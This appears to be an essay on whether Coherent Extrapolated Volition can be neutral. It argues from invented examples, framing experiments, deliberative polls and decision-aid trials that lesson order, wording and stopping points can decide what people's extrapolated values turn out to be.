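A learner who revises her beliefs strictly by Bayes's rule starts out thinking a claim as likely as not, which is odds of 1:1. Lesson A is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so it triples her odds. Lesson B is half as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so it halves them. Her odds go from 1 to 3 to 1.5 if A comes first, and from 1 to 0.5 to 1.5 if B does. Either way, she ends up giving the claim a probability of 0.6.

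This still holds when the lessons overlap, so that she learns less from B once she has heard A. Her final odds depend only on how probable the two lessons are together if the claim is true and how probable they are if it is false. The one complication arises if she knows her teacher chose the order for a reason, because the order is then evidence too, and the two courses no longer contain the same facts.

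Fred is a learner whose values change. He gives the interests of animals a weight of 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1, and will support a farming proposal if the weight is at least 0.35. (All these figures are invented.) Lesson A, a week spent looking after a calf, adds 0.20 to the weight. Lesson B, a hungry winter, halves it.

- A then B: 0.40 rises to 0.60 and falls to 0.30, so Fred opposes the proposal.
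- B then A: 0.40 falls to 0.20 and rises to 0.40, so Fred supports it.

He has the same two experiences in both cases. For a starting weight w, the first order gives 0.5w + 0.10 and the second gives 0.5w + 0.20. The gap is always 0.10, and the order determines the vote of anyone whose starting weight is at least 0.30 but below 0.50. If a large part of a population starts in that range, whoever schedules the experiences can decide the result.

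Bayes's rule is hard to apply to the weight Fred gives animals. The rule tells a person how to revise the probability of a claim, given how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Fred's weight is not the probability of a claim, and there is no obvious figure for how likely a week with a calf would be "if animals matter 0.40". Someone who believes in moral facts could assign a probability to "animals matter a great deal". She would still have to say how much likelier Fred is to grow fond of the calf if the claim is true, and people grow fond of calves for reasons that seem to have little to do with moral facts.

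Desires also change in ways that don't involve inference. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on Brandt's theory, argues that his cognitive psychotherapy conflates psychological conditioning with rational deliberation. The patient tries to undo associations picked up in childhood, partly by learning to distinguish things he had lumped together. On this view, Brandt has described how to get healthy desires, which needn't be the same as rational ones. A Bayesian reaches the same conclusion whatever order the evidence comes in, because of the rule he uses to weigh it. If this view is right, Brandt's patient is doing something other than weighing evidence by that rule, so a designer can't assume on the same grounds that order won't matter for him.

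The example shows that a perfectly predictable learner who learns nothing false can still give opposite answers to two teachers who present the same materials in different orders. It doesn't prove that real people's values depend much on order. Order would make no difference if both lessons added to a weight, or if both multiplied it.

### Herreshoff's objection

CEV's supporters encountered this problem early. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky (2008) identifies what is right with an enormous computation that a person uses all the time but couldn't write down. It includes the arguments that would sway her if she heard them. He can therefore regard his present values as an approximation to the ones he would hold after hearing every argument, insofar as such an extrapolation is coherent.

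In a comment under the post, Marcello Herreshoff doubted that the extrapolation would be coherent even for one person. The order in which she heard the arguments, or her mood, could influence which ones she came to trust, and he expected "nasty butterfly effects", in which tiny differences grow into large ones. He suggested that when someone faces a moral dilemma, parts of her brain are in effect fighting. There is little point in consulting the winner if a cup of coffee would have changed which part won. He asked what the AI should do if a person could end up in more than one "basin of attraction", meaning a stable set of views that many paths lead into, or if there were no basins and her views kept changing.

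Yudkowsky replied that a well-designed AI should act where coherence exists and not otherwise. He did not dispute that order and mood have effects, but he was relying on there being enough questions where those effects don't change the result.

Wei Dai, another contributor to the thread, asked why anyone should expect such questions to exist, and what fraction of all possible computations give the same answer whatever the order of their inputs. He also proposed testing whether a hostile superintelligence could craft an argument that would make you adopt a certain morality and then stop listening to any argument against it. If it could do this to you with one morality and then to somebody else with another, the first speaker would decide what each of you valued. The test assumes that the first speaker has the advantage, but one could rewrite it for cases where the last speaker does.

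Yudkowsky asked in reply whether the idea was that people could end up anywhere, with no clusters across all possible orders. This seems the right question, because dependence on order comes in degrees. If 95% of the possible orders led Fred to reject slavery, a designer who picked one in good faith would have little influence on that question. Dai said yes, then raised a second possibility that is worse in some ways, which is that the paths might cluster in a place with no moral significance. Human minds were not designed to hear all possible moral arguments, so the location of the cluster could be an accident, and perhaps a horrifying one.

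Neither side had evidence about where the paths lead, and it is hard to see how they could have. One commenter pointed out that the extrapolations people have tried in their heads are all short. These seem to settle down, but a chain of thousands of arguments may not. Another commenter asked whether "not act" means anything for an AI that controls everything, since leaving the world alone is also a decision about its future.

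About a decade later, one contributor returned to the thread and accepted most of Herreshoff's point. The contributor imagined a thousand copies of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, living together comfortably and debating until a large supermajority backed a plan, and thought that slightly different versions of this procedure might well lead the world to different outcomes. The contributor would still be content with a version chosen at random, because there can be many acceptable answers without every answer being acceptable.

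That is a reasonable point about whether the result would be good, but making it means giving up the claim of invariance. The draw would be random only among procedures that somebody had already judged honest and sensible, and using a thousand copies of one particular man is clearly a designer's choice.

### The same facts in different words

Brandt's patient calls each relevant fact to mind repeatedly and vividly. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman objects that a person can represent the same facts in many ways, and that the representation he uses can affect what he wants. Brandt's instructions specify which facts the patient thinks about, but not how he represents them.

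Suppose Fred needs to learn that a drought killed ten thousand people. He could study a table of deaths by district, look at a photograph of one starving child, or listen to a survivor's account of the official who hoarded the grain. All three can be accurate, but depending on which he gets, he might want to set up a grain reserve, adopt the child or punish the official. Choosing the most vivid version doesn't help much, since that favours whatever is easiest to picture, such as one child rather than ten thousand deaths.

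Brandt has a partial defence. According to Velleman, Brandt requires the information to have a specific effect, meaning that it affects only particular desires. This presumably excludes material that just makes the patient gloomy about everything, which answers part of Herreshoff's worry about mood. But the photograph easily meets this requirement, because its effect on Fred is highly specific.

Admittedly, the photograph contains facts the table lacks. Researchers who study framing try to remove that difference by giving people the same numbers in different words. In the best-known experiment, described in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes.

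- One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option got 72% of the votes.
- Another group of 155 chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, with a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The certain option got 22%.

The two certain options appear to be the same, since saving 200 out of 600 people means that 400 die. The gambles are the same too. Yet the share of people choosing the certain option differed by 50 percentage points between the two versions.

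In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker and colleagues used a choice closer to real life. They asked patients, doctors and graduate students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some people read how many patients out of 100 were alive after treatment, after one year and after five years (90, 68 and 34 for surgery; 100, 77 and 22 for radiation). Others read the same results as numbers of deaths, such as 10 deaths after surgery instead of 90 survivors. Of those who knew which treatment was which, 18% preferred radiation when they read about survival and 44% when they read about deaths. The wording affected doctors at least as much as patients.

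A likely explanation is that surgery's main drawback comes at the beginning. The difference between ten deaths and none looks larger than the difference between 90 survivors and 100. No one lied to either group, and both had equivalent information.

Klein and colleagues (2014) replicated the disease result as one of 13 experiments in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, but found an effect roughly half as large as the original. David Mandel argued in the same year that some people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", and reported that the effect disappeared when the wording said "exactly". If he is right, the respondents were less irrational than they seem, because the two wordings told them slightly different things. It would also mean that a designer could believe two versions of a lesson convey the same facts when the pupils understand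 them differently.

The designers could try showing Fred every wording. Kahneman and Tversky describe a similar case in *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), where they report that the inconsistency survives when the same person answers both versions within a few minutes. When they pointed out the conflict, people were typically puzzled. They still wanted the safe option in one version and the gamble in the other, but they also wanted to be consistent. Seeing both wordings would therefore help Fred notice the problem without giving him an answer. In Yudkowsky's terms, the conflict would show up as muddle. If the procedure has to return a definite verdict, something must break the tie, and it could easily be whichever wording Fred read last.

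### Whether better thinkers are immune

The extrapolated Fred is supposed to be wiser than the people in these experiments. Professional philosophers are a rough stand-in, since they have spent years comparing moral arguments and should know the standard cases well. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) tested whether this protects them, in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*

Some of their cases were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push someone into its path. Most people think pushing is worse. But people who consider the push first tend to judge turning the trolley more harshly, so they are more likely to rate the two acts alike.

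The order of the cases affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as it affected those of other academics and of people outside universities. It also substantially affected whether the philosophers went on to support general principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using a person's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Many of them must have had a view on that doctrine for years.

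The two researchers studied the question again in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), which included a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Making people wait and think about other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effects. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they were familiar with the problems, had stable opinions about them, or were experts on the issue.

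We can learn only so much about a fifty-year education from a questionnaire. These effects appeared within minutes, and they may fade just as fast. If anything, a philosopher whose answer depends on the previous question has been influenced by something recent and trivial, whereas Herreshoff was worried about early lessons that permanently change how a person develops. The finding about principles is the most relevant to his worry. A person who adopts a principle in week one uses it to judge the arguments in week two, so a small influence on the principle could lead to a lasting difference, though nobody has shown whether it usually does.

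Philosophers are also only human, and an AI could extrapolate Fred into something much more careful. But if the designers remove Fred's sensitivity to wording, they have to replace it with a rule for what he wants when wording no longer affects him. In the disease problem, they have to decide whether the real Fred is the cautious one or the gambler.

### When the learner is no longer Fred

The longer people are educated, the less they resemble who they were at the start. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief of his tribe. In other circumstances, the same man might have become a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules) could end up with every cell off. The post concludes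 that he doesn't "really" want either. He wants what his education and surroundings have led him to want, so teaching him more replaces the goals it was supposed to reveal.

Its clearest example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. A man who would have cooperated studies game theory and then betrays his partner for a larger payoff. It is unclear whether the course helped him achieve his goal or removed one of his goals.

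Commenters under the post offered several replies. One amounts to Railton's device of asking Lonnie-Plus what he would want for Lonnie, since a person can sensibly recommend a film he doesn't want to see again. This works when the later Fred is merely bored with hunting or no longer needs it. It helps less when he has come to think hunting is cruel, because he will then sincerely advise the earlier Fred to give it up.

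Another commenter thinks that the goals in these examples were always means to other ends. Hardly anyone studies cellular automata for their own sake, and both men may want status or the pleasure of solving a puzzle. If so, education has changed their methods but not their values. This may well be true, but a goal has to be very general to apply in both the forest and the computer laboratory. A goal that general, such as wanting the respect of one's peers, gives an AI little guidance because it is compatible with almost any future in which people have peers.

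In the prisoner's dilemma example, the same commenter holds that game theory can properly change the man's mind only by showing him a better way to get what he already wanted, and that if it did anything else, he has confused himself. That rule would be useful for deciding which lessons to trust, but applying it requires knowing what he wanted before the course. The example leaves open whether he cared about his partner or only about the payoff.

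Yudkowsky has a test that rules out the crudest cases. In *The Meaning of Right* he imagines that someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. Killing would not become right, he says, because by "right" he doesn't mean whatever his future self wants. A later self therefore has authority only if arguments that the earlier self would accept have led there. But the argument in Dai's test, which converts its hearer and closes his mind, works like the pill even though it is an argument. A long education may also transform someone without any single step looking like a pill. Each year's Fred may fully recognise himself in the next year's, up to the fiftieth, even though the first Fred would find the last one a stranger. The course may never stop if the designers ask each Fred in turn whether to go on, but if they ask only the first, it may stop before he has learned much.

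### No standard way to scale a person up

Richard Ngo points out in *Realism about rationality* (2018) that there is no canonical way to scale up a human being. A program that calculates the digits of pi can be scaled up in only one sense that matters, which is that it produces more correct digits. Without a similarly natural direction in which to improve a person, "further" has no definite meaning.

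"Twice as smart, with ten times as long to think and ten times as much information" combines three improvements, which the designers could make in any proportion. Fred may become a scholar if he has a vast memory and ordinary patience, or a monk if he has an ordinary memory and endless patience. Being smarter could also involve several separate improvements, because nobody has said whether it includes imagining other people's feelings better or only reasoning better about means and ends.

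Even extra time to think can be given in different ways. If Fred thinks ten times as fast while everyone else stays as they are, he gets ten years of thought in a year, but he spends most of it waiting for other people to reply. Speeding everyone up together avoids this and gives him a different education. In the discussion under *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky says he would want extrapolation to cross gaps as wide as the one between Archimedes and the modern world. He calls it an interesting question whether Archimedes could cross that gap by thinking alone in a spacesuit. If he couldn't, crossing it depends partly on the other people in the simulation.

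With pi, the standard method comes from a fixed goal. The program exists to produce digits, so more digits are better. Fred's goal is what the designers are trying to find, so they can't use it to decide which of his abilities to improve.

### How the stopping point can choose the answer

The two lessons about animals show how much can depend on when the course ends. Suppose Fred keeps alternating between them, a week with a calf and then a hungry winter, and each has the same effect every time. The table shows the results for two people, who start with weights of 0.10 and 0.80. As before, they support the proposal if their weight is at least 0.35.

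| Lessons so far | Last lesson | Started at 0.10 | Started at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.300 | 1.000 |
| 2 | B | 0.150 | 0.500 |
| 3 | A | 0.350 | 0.700 |
| 4 | B | 0.175 | 0.350 |
| 5 | A | 0.375 | 0.550 |
| 6 | B | 0.188 | 0.275 |
| 7 | A | 0.388 | 0.475 |
| 8 | B | 0.194 | 0.238 |

Each round halves the difference between them, from 0.70 at the start to about 0.04 after eight lessons. In the long run, both alternate between 0.40 after lesson A and 0.20 after lesson B wherever they started, so with enough education their values depend only on the timetable.

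After one lesson the two people disagree about the proposal. After five they both support it, after six they both oppose it, and after seven they both support it again. An AI that acted only where people's wishes cohere would find full agreement after five, six or seven lessons, and could confidently act on it. It would notice a problem only if it compared one stopping point with another. The example shows that a longer course isn't automatically fairer, but it isn't a forecast, because real people presumably don't respond to their hundredth calf as they did to their first.

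A designer who can see the verdicts has an even easier time. Suppose Fred's answer at any given stopping point has a 30% chance of being the one she hopes for, and that his answers at five possible stopping points are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of them suits her is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

A real person's successive answers would be closely related, which lowers the figure. Still, she could get her way most of the time by truthfully announcing what Fred thought after 17 years. Yudkowsky's ban on trying one version after another is meant to prevent this, but it can't stop a designer who has a good idea of where the course is heading and fixes the date in advance, as the al-Qaeda programmers in his example did with medium distance.

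Fixing the length of the extrapolation at, for example, fifty years is neutral about the answer only in form, because somebody has to choose the number and the choice may affect the result. Some supporters of CEV would stop at a moderately superhuman level. They compare extrapolation to a ball rolling into a valley that looks smooth from far away but is full of small hollows. A modest improvement in Fred's abilities would be enough to show the valley's general direction, and going further would only decide which hollow he ends up in. This makes sense if there is only one valley, but if there are several, Fred may already have entered one before he reaches the moderate level.

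The more natural rule is to stop when Fred's views stop changing. It would at least give no verdict in the case of the calf and the winter, where his views never settle. But Fred's views could stop changing because he has thought the matter through, has joined a group that punishes doubt, or has met the argument in Dai's test and no longer listens to anyone. These look the same from the outside. Designers could check by giving Fred a strong objection and seeing whether he changes his mind, but they would then have to decide which objections are strong enough to count and how many he has to hear before they let him stop.

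## What happens when real people are informed before they are asked

Researchers have informed voters for a weekend, and patients for a few minutes, and then asked them what they wanted. Nobody has tried this with fifty years of teaching, but the people who run these short exercises face the same choices as the designers of CEV on a much smaller scale, and they can measure opinions before and after. Their results are the closest thing we have to evidence about how much a curriculum matters.

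### A weekend in Dallas

A deliberative poll is meant to show what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*

1. The organisers recruit a random sample of the public, stratified so that it resembles the whole population.
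2. Participants fill in a questionnaire before seeing any material.
3. They receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the topics has already checked these for balance and accuracy.
4. They discuss the proposals in small groups, to which the organisers assign them at random. Trained moderators raise the arguments on both sides and hide their own views.
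5. Each group agrees on questions to put to panels of experts who disagree with one another.
6. Participants answer the first questionnaire again, in confidence. They never vote or try to reach a group decision.

Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without getting the materials or joining the discussions.

For America in One Room, held in Dallas in September 2019, the survey organisation NORC recruited 526 registered voters, who met from Thursday to Sunday. All but three finished. The control group had 844 members. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26 of these, the parties began far apart, with majorities on opposite sides and at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale.

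The largest shifts in support on those 26 proposals included the following.

| Proposal | Party | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Let people brought to the US illegally as children stay (DACA) | Republicans | 36% | 61% |
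| Fund a bond for every newborn child | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

The control group's opinions hardly moved, so the weekend almost certainly caused these changes. But even in Dallas, the average ratings of a Green New Deal moved only from 8.1 to 7.9 among Democrats and from 3.5 to 3.0 among Republicans, and neither change was statistically significant.

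Republicans moved towards the Democrats' position on all five of the polarised immigration proposals. Fishkin and colleagues say that this happened despite every effort to present both sides. Several spending proposals also lost support among Democrats, including the bond for newborns, a centrepiece of a Democratic presidential candidate's campaign. This makes it unlikely that the effort failed because the organisers wanted to help one party.

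The briefing materials could still have favoured views that belong to neither party. Support for trade, sympathy for refugees and caution about public spending are common among the sort of policy experts who write and check such materials. Most people may also come to hold these views once they know more. The results fit both explanations, because the control group did not attend the weekend. To tell the two apart, the organisers would need to give a second sample of voters different briefings that had passed the same checks.

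The participants also came to like each other more. Democrats' average rating of Republicans, on a scale from cold to warm, rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and described their experiences in the discussion. A Republican who softened on immigration after hearing such a story may have learned something about how immigrants live, or he may have warmed to the person telling it. A questionnaire can't show whether he was informed or changed, which is the distinction that caused trouble for Sobel's advisors.

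### Who decides what the sides are

The organisers of America in One Room took most of their topics from an earlier survey about what the public wanted presidential candidates to discuss. The proposals came from candidates of both parties and other policy makers, and experts with opposing views vetted the arguments. The briefings left out the candidates' names so that people would judge the ideas and not the politicians.

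This is a serious safeguard, because if a sentence is slanted against one side, someone on the committee has the knowledge and motive to object. It works less well for interests that neither side represents. The sample contained only registered voters, so the participants could hear about the undocumented immigrants whose future they were discussing only through other people's stories.

An adversarial check may also miss assumptions that both sides share. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room Results*, the briefing booklet contained background analysis as well as competing arguments. Each argument has a counterargument beside it, but the background sets out what the issue is about. An immigration background that begins with border crossings prepares the reader for a different debate from one that begins with labour shortages, yet Republicans and Democrats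 might both accept either version.

Balance is also hard to define when one side has much stronger evidence. Giving both sides equal space can make the weak case look as good as the strong one. Dividing the space in proportion to the strength of the evidence avoids this, but someone must then judge the evidence beforehand, which was supposed to be the participants' job.

American politics has two parties, each with its own proposals and experts. Most of the questions CEV is meant to answer, including Fred's about AI, have no established parties, so the designers would have to decide which positions count as sides before inviting anyone to represent them.

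Participants can help check the teaching for bias, since they can notice a pushy moderator. In Dallas, more than 90% of them strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. But participants are unlikely to notice when an argument they have never heard is left out.

Other critics worry more about the discussion than about the briefings. *Citizens’ assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, argues that discussion can magnify a flawed argument because people stop judging independently. It relies on a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose each of 11 jurors has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If ten follow the eleventh, the majority will be right only 60% of the time.

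The theorem assumes that there is a correct answer, which may not be true of values. The worry about magnification applies even if there isn't one, since a persuasive speaker can pull ten people towards her values as easily as towards her view of the facts. Deliberative polls offer some protection, because participants don't have to agree on a verdict and their final answers are private. But groups in Dallas averaged about 13 people and stayed together for three days, which gave a forceful member time to influence the others.

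With 523 participants, there must have been about 40 such groups. They all had the same briefings and experts but different conversations. If groups that started with similar opinions ended far apart, it would suggest that people's opinions depended on whom they talked with as well as on the facts. CEV has people grow up "farther together", so its designers would need to know whether this happens.

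### Reading or talking

If discussion has its own influence, designers might prefer to give people the information and let them think alone. *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (Goodin and Niemeyer, 2003) offers some support for this. Goodin and Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people who hear evidence and then deliberate. The jury considered the future of the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Australian rainforest, and the jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer attribute much of this to what they call "deliberation within", in which people weigh the arguments in their own heads.

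Fishkin and colleagues report nearly the opposite. They say that when researchers have separated the parts of a deliberative poll, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

Part of the disagreement may come from the order of events. The jury heard the evidence first, when its members had the most to learn. If most of the persuading was over before they began their discussion, the discussion couldn't change their views much, even if it would have changed them a great deal had it come first.

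The jurors also knew that they would soon have to discuss the issue with one another. Fishkin and colleagues cite the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who found that people reason more carefully when they expect to justify their judgements or have them made public. The same booklet may therefore affect a juror more than someone who gets it in the post. If so, a curriculum for Fred has to specify both what he reads and whom he will have to justify his judgements to.

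One small jury can't settle this, and both findings may be right for the settings they come from. Either would leave room for programmer bias. If information changes people's views more than discussion does, the people who select the information have most of the influence. If discussion matters more, much of the influence passes to the participants, but the designers decide how to select them.

It is also unclear how long the effects last. Participants in Dallas answered the final questionnaire just before they left. In later surveys, Fishkin and colleagues found that some effects had faded, although participants' voting intentions still differed dramatically from the control group's more than a year later. PolicyEd (2022), a Hoover Institution teaching site, assumes in a discussion question that people "ultimately went back to their old views".

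Even if people returned completely to their old views, the reason would be unclear. The weekend may have only briefly disturbed their settled opinions, or they may have learned something and then been persuaded otherwise by a year of partisan news. An extrapolation that stopped on the Sunday would give a different answer from one that stopped a year later, and neither the weekend nor ordinary life is a neutral influence on people's views.

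### Estimating informed opinion without teaching anyone

Political scientists have a cheaper method that seems to avoid most of these choices. They compare people who already know a lot with otherwise similar people who know little, so they don't have to teach anyone. If well-informed farmers hold different views from poorly informed farmers, researchers take the difference as an estimate of how information would change farmers' views.

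Suppose a district of 10,000 people is considering a dam. (These figures are invented.)

| | Well informed | Of whom support the dam | Poorly informed | Of whom support the dam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 1,200 | 30% | 4,800 | 60% |
| Townspeople | 2,400 | 70% | 1,600 | 50% |

At present 5,720 people support the dam, or 57%. Simply polling the well informed gives almost the same figure, but that is misleading because two thirds of them live in the town, while most of the district farms. The better estimate keeps the mix of farmers and townspeople as it is and gives everyone in each group the opinions of its well-informed members:

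0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 70% = 46%.

A regression does the same with many characteristics at once. Let x be 1 for a farmer and 0 for a townsperson, and let k be a person's knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1. The model for the dam is

probability of support = 0.5 + 0.1x + k(0.2 − 0.5x).

The part in brackets lets knowledge affect each group differently, so that it raises support by 20 points in the town and lowers it by 30 on the farms. The researcher fits such a model to a survey, sets k to 1 for everyone, leaves all other characteristics unchanged, and averages the predictions.

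Larry Bartels (1996) applied this idea to six American presidential elections in *Uninformed Votes*. His model included characteristics such as age, income, race, sex and religion. He estimated that being fully informed would change a voter's chance of supporting a given candidate by about ten percentage points on average. These differences partly cancelled out across the electorate, but sitting presidents still did almost five points better than they would have among fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better.

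Scott Althaus applied a similar method to policy opinions in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). His simulated informed public was more progressive than the real one on many social questions and more inclined to limit the size of government. This is somewhat like the Dallas results, where Republicans moved left on immigration and Democrats moved right on some spending. The two methods are quite different and may have found the same effect of knowledge, or both may reflect the outlook of well-educated Americans, who tend to score well on knowledge tests and tend to be the people who write briefing booklets.

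The method's main weakness is that it assumes the people it compares are otherwise alike. Suppose the farmers' opinions about the dam depend entirely on where their land is. The dam would flood the low ground, so only 20% of the 1,920 farmers there support it, compared with 70% of the 4,080 on higher ground. Of the low-ground farmers, 960 have studied the plans, but only 240 of the others have. These figures produce exactly the percentages in the table, even though knowledge has no effect on any farmer's opinion.

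In that case, informing everyone would leave the farmers' support unchanged and raise support only in the town. True informed support would be 60%, but a model that left out the position of the farms would put it at 46% and wrongly show a majority against the dam. Adding land to the model would fix this example, but a researcher who doesn't know that land matters won't think to add it.

Someone also has to decide what counts as being informed. Bartels used survey interviewers' ratings of how much each person seemed to know about politics. Althaus counted correct answers to factual questions, such as which party controlled the House of Representatives. Both are reasonable measures, but a person can score well on them and still know little about a particular issue, such as how a dam affects a river.

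In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Martin Gilens (2001) gave randomly chosen people specific facts, such as the crime rate or the share of the federal budget spent on foreign aid. The facts changed their opinions on policy, and the effect was greatest among people who already scored high on general political knowledge. So the people whose views stand in for "fully informed" opinion in the other studies were still missing facts that would have changed their minds.

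One advantage of the method for value extrapolation is that it is easier to repeat than a weekend gathering like the one in Dallas. Anyone with the survey data can redo the calculation with a different quiz or a different list of characteristics and see within an afternoon whether the answer changes.

But it only replaces the designers' curriculum with the one society has already given its better-informed members through schools, newspapers and workplaces. It also can't go beyond what somebody already knows. Nobody in Fred's band of hunter-gatherers is well informed about AI, so nobody's views on it could stand in for his.

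### Leaflets for patients

Medicine has far more trials of informing people before asking them than politics does, because patients often face choices that depend on what they care about. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out such a choice, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps the patient work out which matter most to her.

The International Patient Decision Aid Standards give developers a checklist for balance. An aid should show the good and bad features of each option in equal detail, and in the same typeface and order. It should use the same denominator and time period when it compares risks, and give figures in both positive and negative terms, such as how many patients survive and how many die. This last rule is a direct response to framing experiments like the one on lung cancer.

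These are good rules about presentation, but they give less guidance on which harms to include in the leaflet or how many pages a patient should read before she chooses.

Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) combined 209 trials, involving 107,698 participants, in the latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*. All the trials compared an aid with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing. Patients who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests and were almost twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. They were also 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that fitted their values. Cochrane has only moderate confidence in this last result, because just 21 trials measured it.

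Those are large benefits, and patients who used the aids were no more likely to regret their decisions. But a choice can fit a person's values because the aid changed both. In one common version of the measure, researchers ask about a patient's attitude to a test after she has read the aid, then check whether her intention to have the test matches that attitude. If the aid made her dislike the test and she decided against it, she would count as choosing in line with her values, and so would a patient who read a different aid, came to like the test and decided to have it.

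The absence of regret is similarly limited. It covers only the second half of the endorsement standard, since Bob the conspiracy theorist had no regrets either.

Decision aids seem to change some of the choices people make. In the 2014 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, patients who used one were about a fifth less likely to choose major elective surgery and 13% less likely to choose a PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. The effect on PSA testing is less certain, because *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, a review of 19 trials with 12,781 men, found that the aids may have had no effect on whether men were screened.

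The drop in surgery could mean that patients normally expect too much from operations and that accurate information corrects this. It could also mean that people who write decision aids tend to think surgeons operate too often. A comparison with usual care can show the effect of informing patients, but not whether a different author would have led them to a different choice.

### Two balanced leaflets compared

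For that, researchers have to give comparable people different versions of a balanced curriculum. In *Evaluating two decision aids for Australian men supporting informed decisions*, Pickles, Kazda and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 3,722 men aged 45 to 60 to read either a ten-page aid they had written on PSA testing or a two-page version of it.

Of the men who read the long version, 53% intended to have a test, compared with 59% of those who read the short version. Neither leaflet was dishonest. In both groups, about half the men called their leaflet completely balanced, and a third thought it leaned towards screening.

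In the notation used earlier, this is a small failure of invariance, because V(p, e) changed when only the length of the leaflet did. The six-point gap is the minimum share of men whose answer depended on the version they read. If the long leaflet dissuaded ten men in a hundred from having the test and persuaded four others to have it, the gap would still be six points, although the version would have changed fourteen men's answers.

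Dropouts may explain some of the difference. About 16% of the men assigned to the long aid dropped out before answering, compared with 13% for the short one, and men patient enough to read ten pages may feel differently about tests than other men do.

The easiest defence of the long leaflet is that its readers knew more. Of these readers, 34% picked the best description of overdiagnosis (finding a cancer that would never have caused any trouble), against 24% of the others. Someone who holds the correctness standard could say that the short leaflet left out something important and that the long one moved men nearer to the right answer.

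The longer version may have informed men better, but more of those who read the short version could say how many men the test would overdiagnose (33% against 29%). And if ten pages are better than two, twenty might be better still, and might move the figure again in either direction.

Pickles and colleagues write that improving public knowledge of the downsides of cancer screening is a priority for research. Their longer leaflet had more room for those downsides, and its readers were less keen on screening. The researchers did nothing underhand, and they may well be right about what men need to know. But the leaflet meets the no-steering standard only if authors who thought men were too reluctant to be screened would have filled the extra eight pages in the same way.

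The 2014 Cochrane review has a similar comparison. In three trials, women who used a detailed aid were 27% less likely to choose hormone therapy for the menopause than women who used a simple one. If 30 in 100 would choose it after the simple aid, about 22 would after the detailed one. The margin of error is wide, though, ranging from a 45% drop to a 2% drop.

Tests of order are even harder to find. Farrar and colleagues (2010) came close with a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut. Half the participants discussed an airport and then the sharing of tax revenue between towns, and the other half did the reverse. But they varied the order to separate the effect of discussing a topic from the effects of everything else about the event, and the two topics had little to do with each other. Fred's order problem comes from lessons on the same question, where the first lesson changes how he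 takes the second.

These experiments are few partly because researchers usually want to know whether informing people works at all, and a control group that learns nothing is the best way to find out. Disciplines have also studied deliberation separately, without a shared body of work to build on, as Gastil (2018) notes in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation*.

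In a proper test of invariance, two or more teams with different values would each write a complete course on the same question. People on all sides would have to approve each course as balanced, and the organisers would then assign participants to the courses at random. The test would cost more than an ordinary deliberative poll but would need no new methods.

Pickles and colleagues found a much smaller gap than the 50 points between the two wordings of the disease problem, which is mildly reassuring about careful, balanced teaching. But one team wrote both leaflets, using the same figures, for a decision that takes a few minutes to explain. Two teams that disagreed with each other, and had years to teach and no agreed list of relevant facts, could differ much more.

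## Using an AI system as the teacher

If the answer depends on which team writes the lessons, the designers might have an AI system write them instead. It could draw on more sources than any team and adapt the course as Fred learned. No person would have to decide whether he looks after the calf before or after the hungry winter. Yudkowsky's proposal nearly requires this, because he trusts only an AI with a long extrapolation. But people still have to build the teacher, and how they build it affects what it teaches.

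### Where a model's choice of facts comes from

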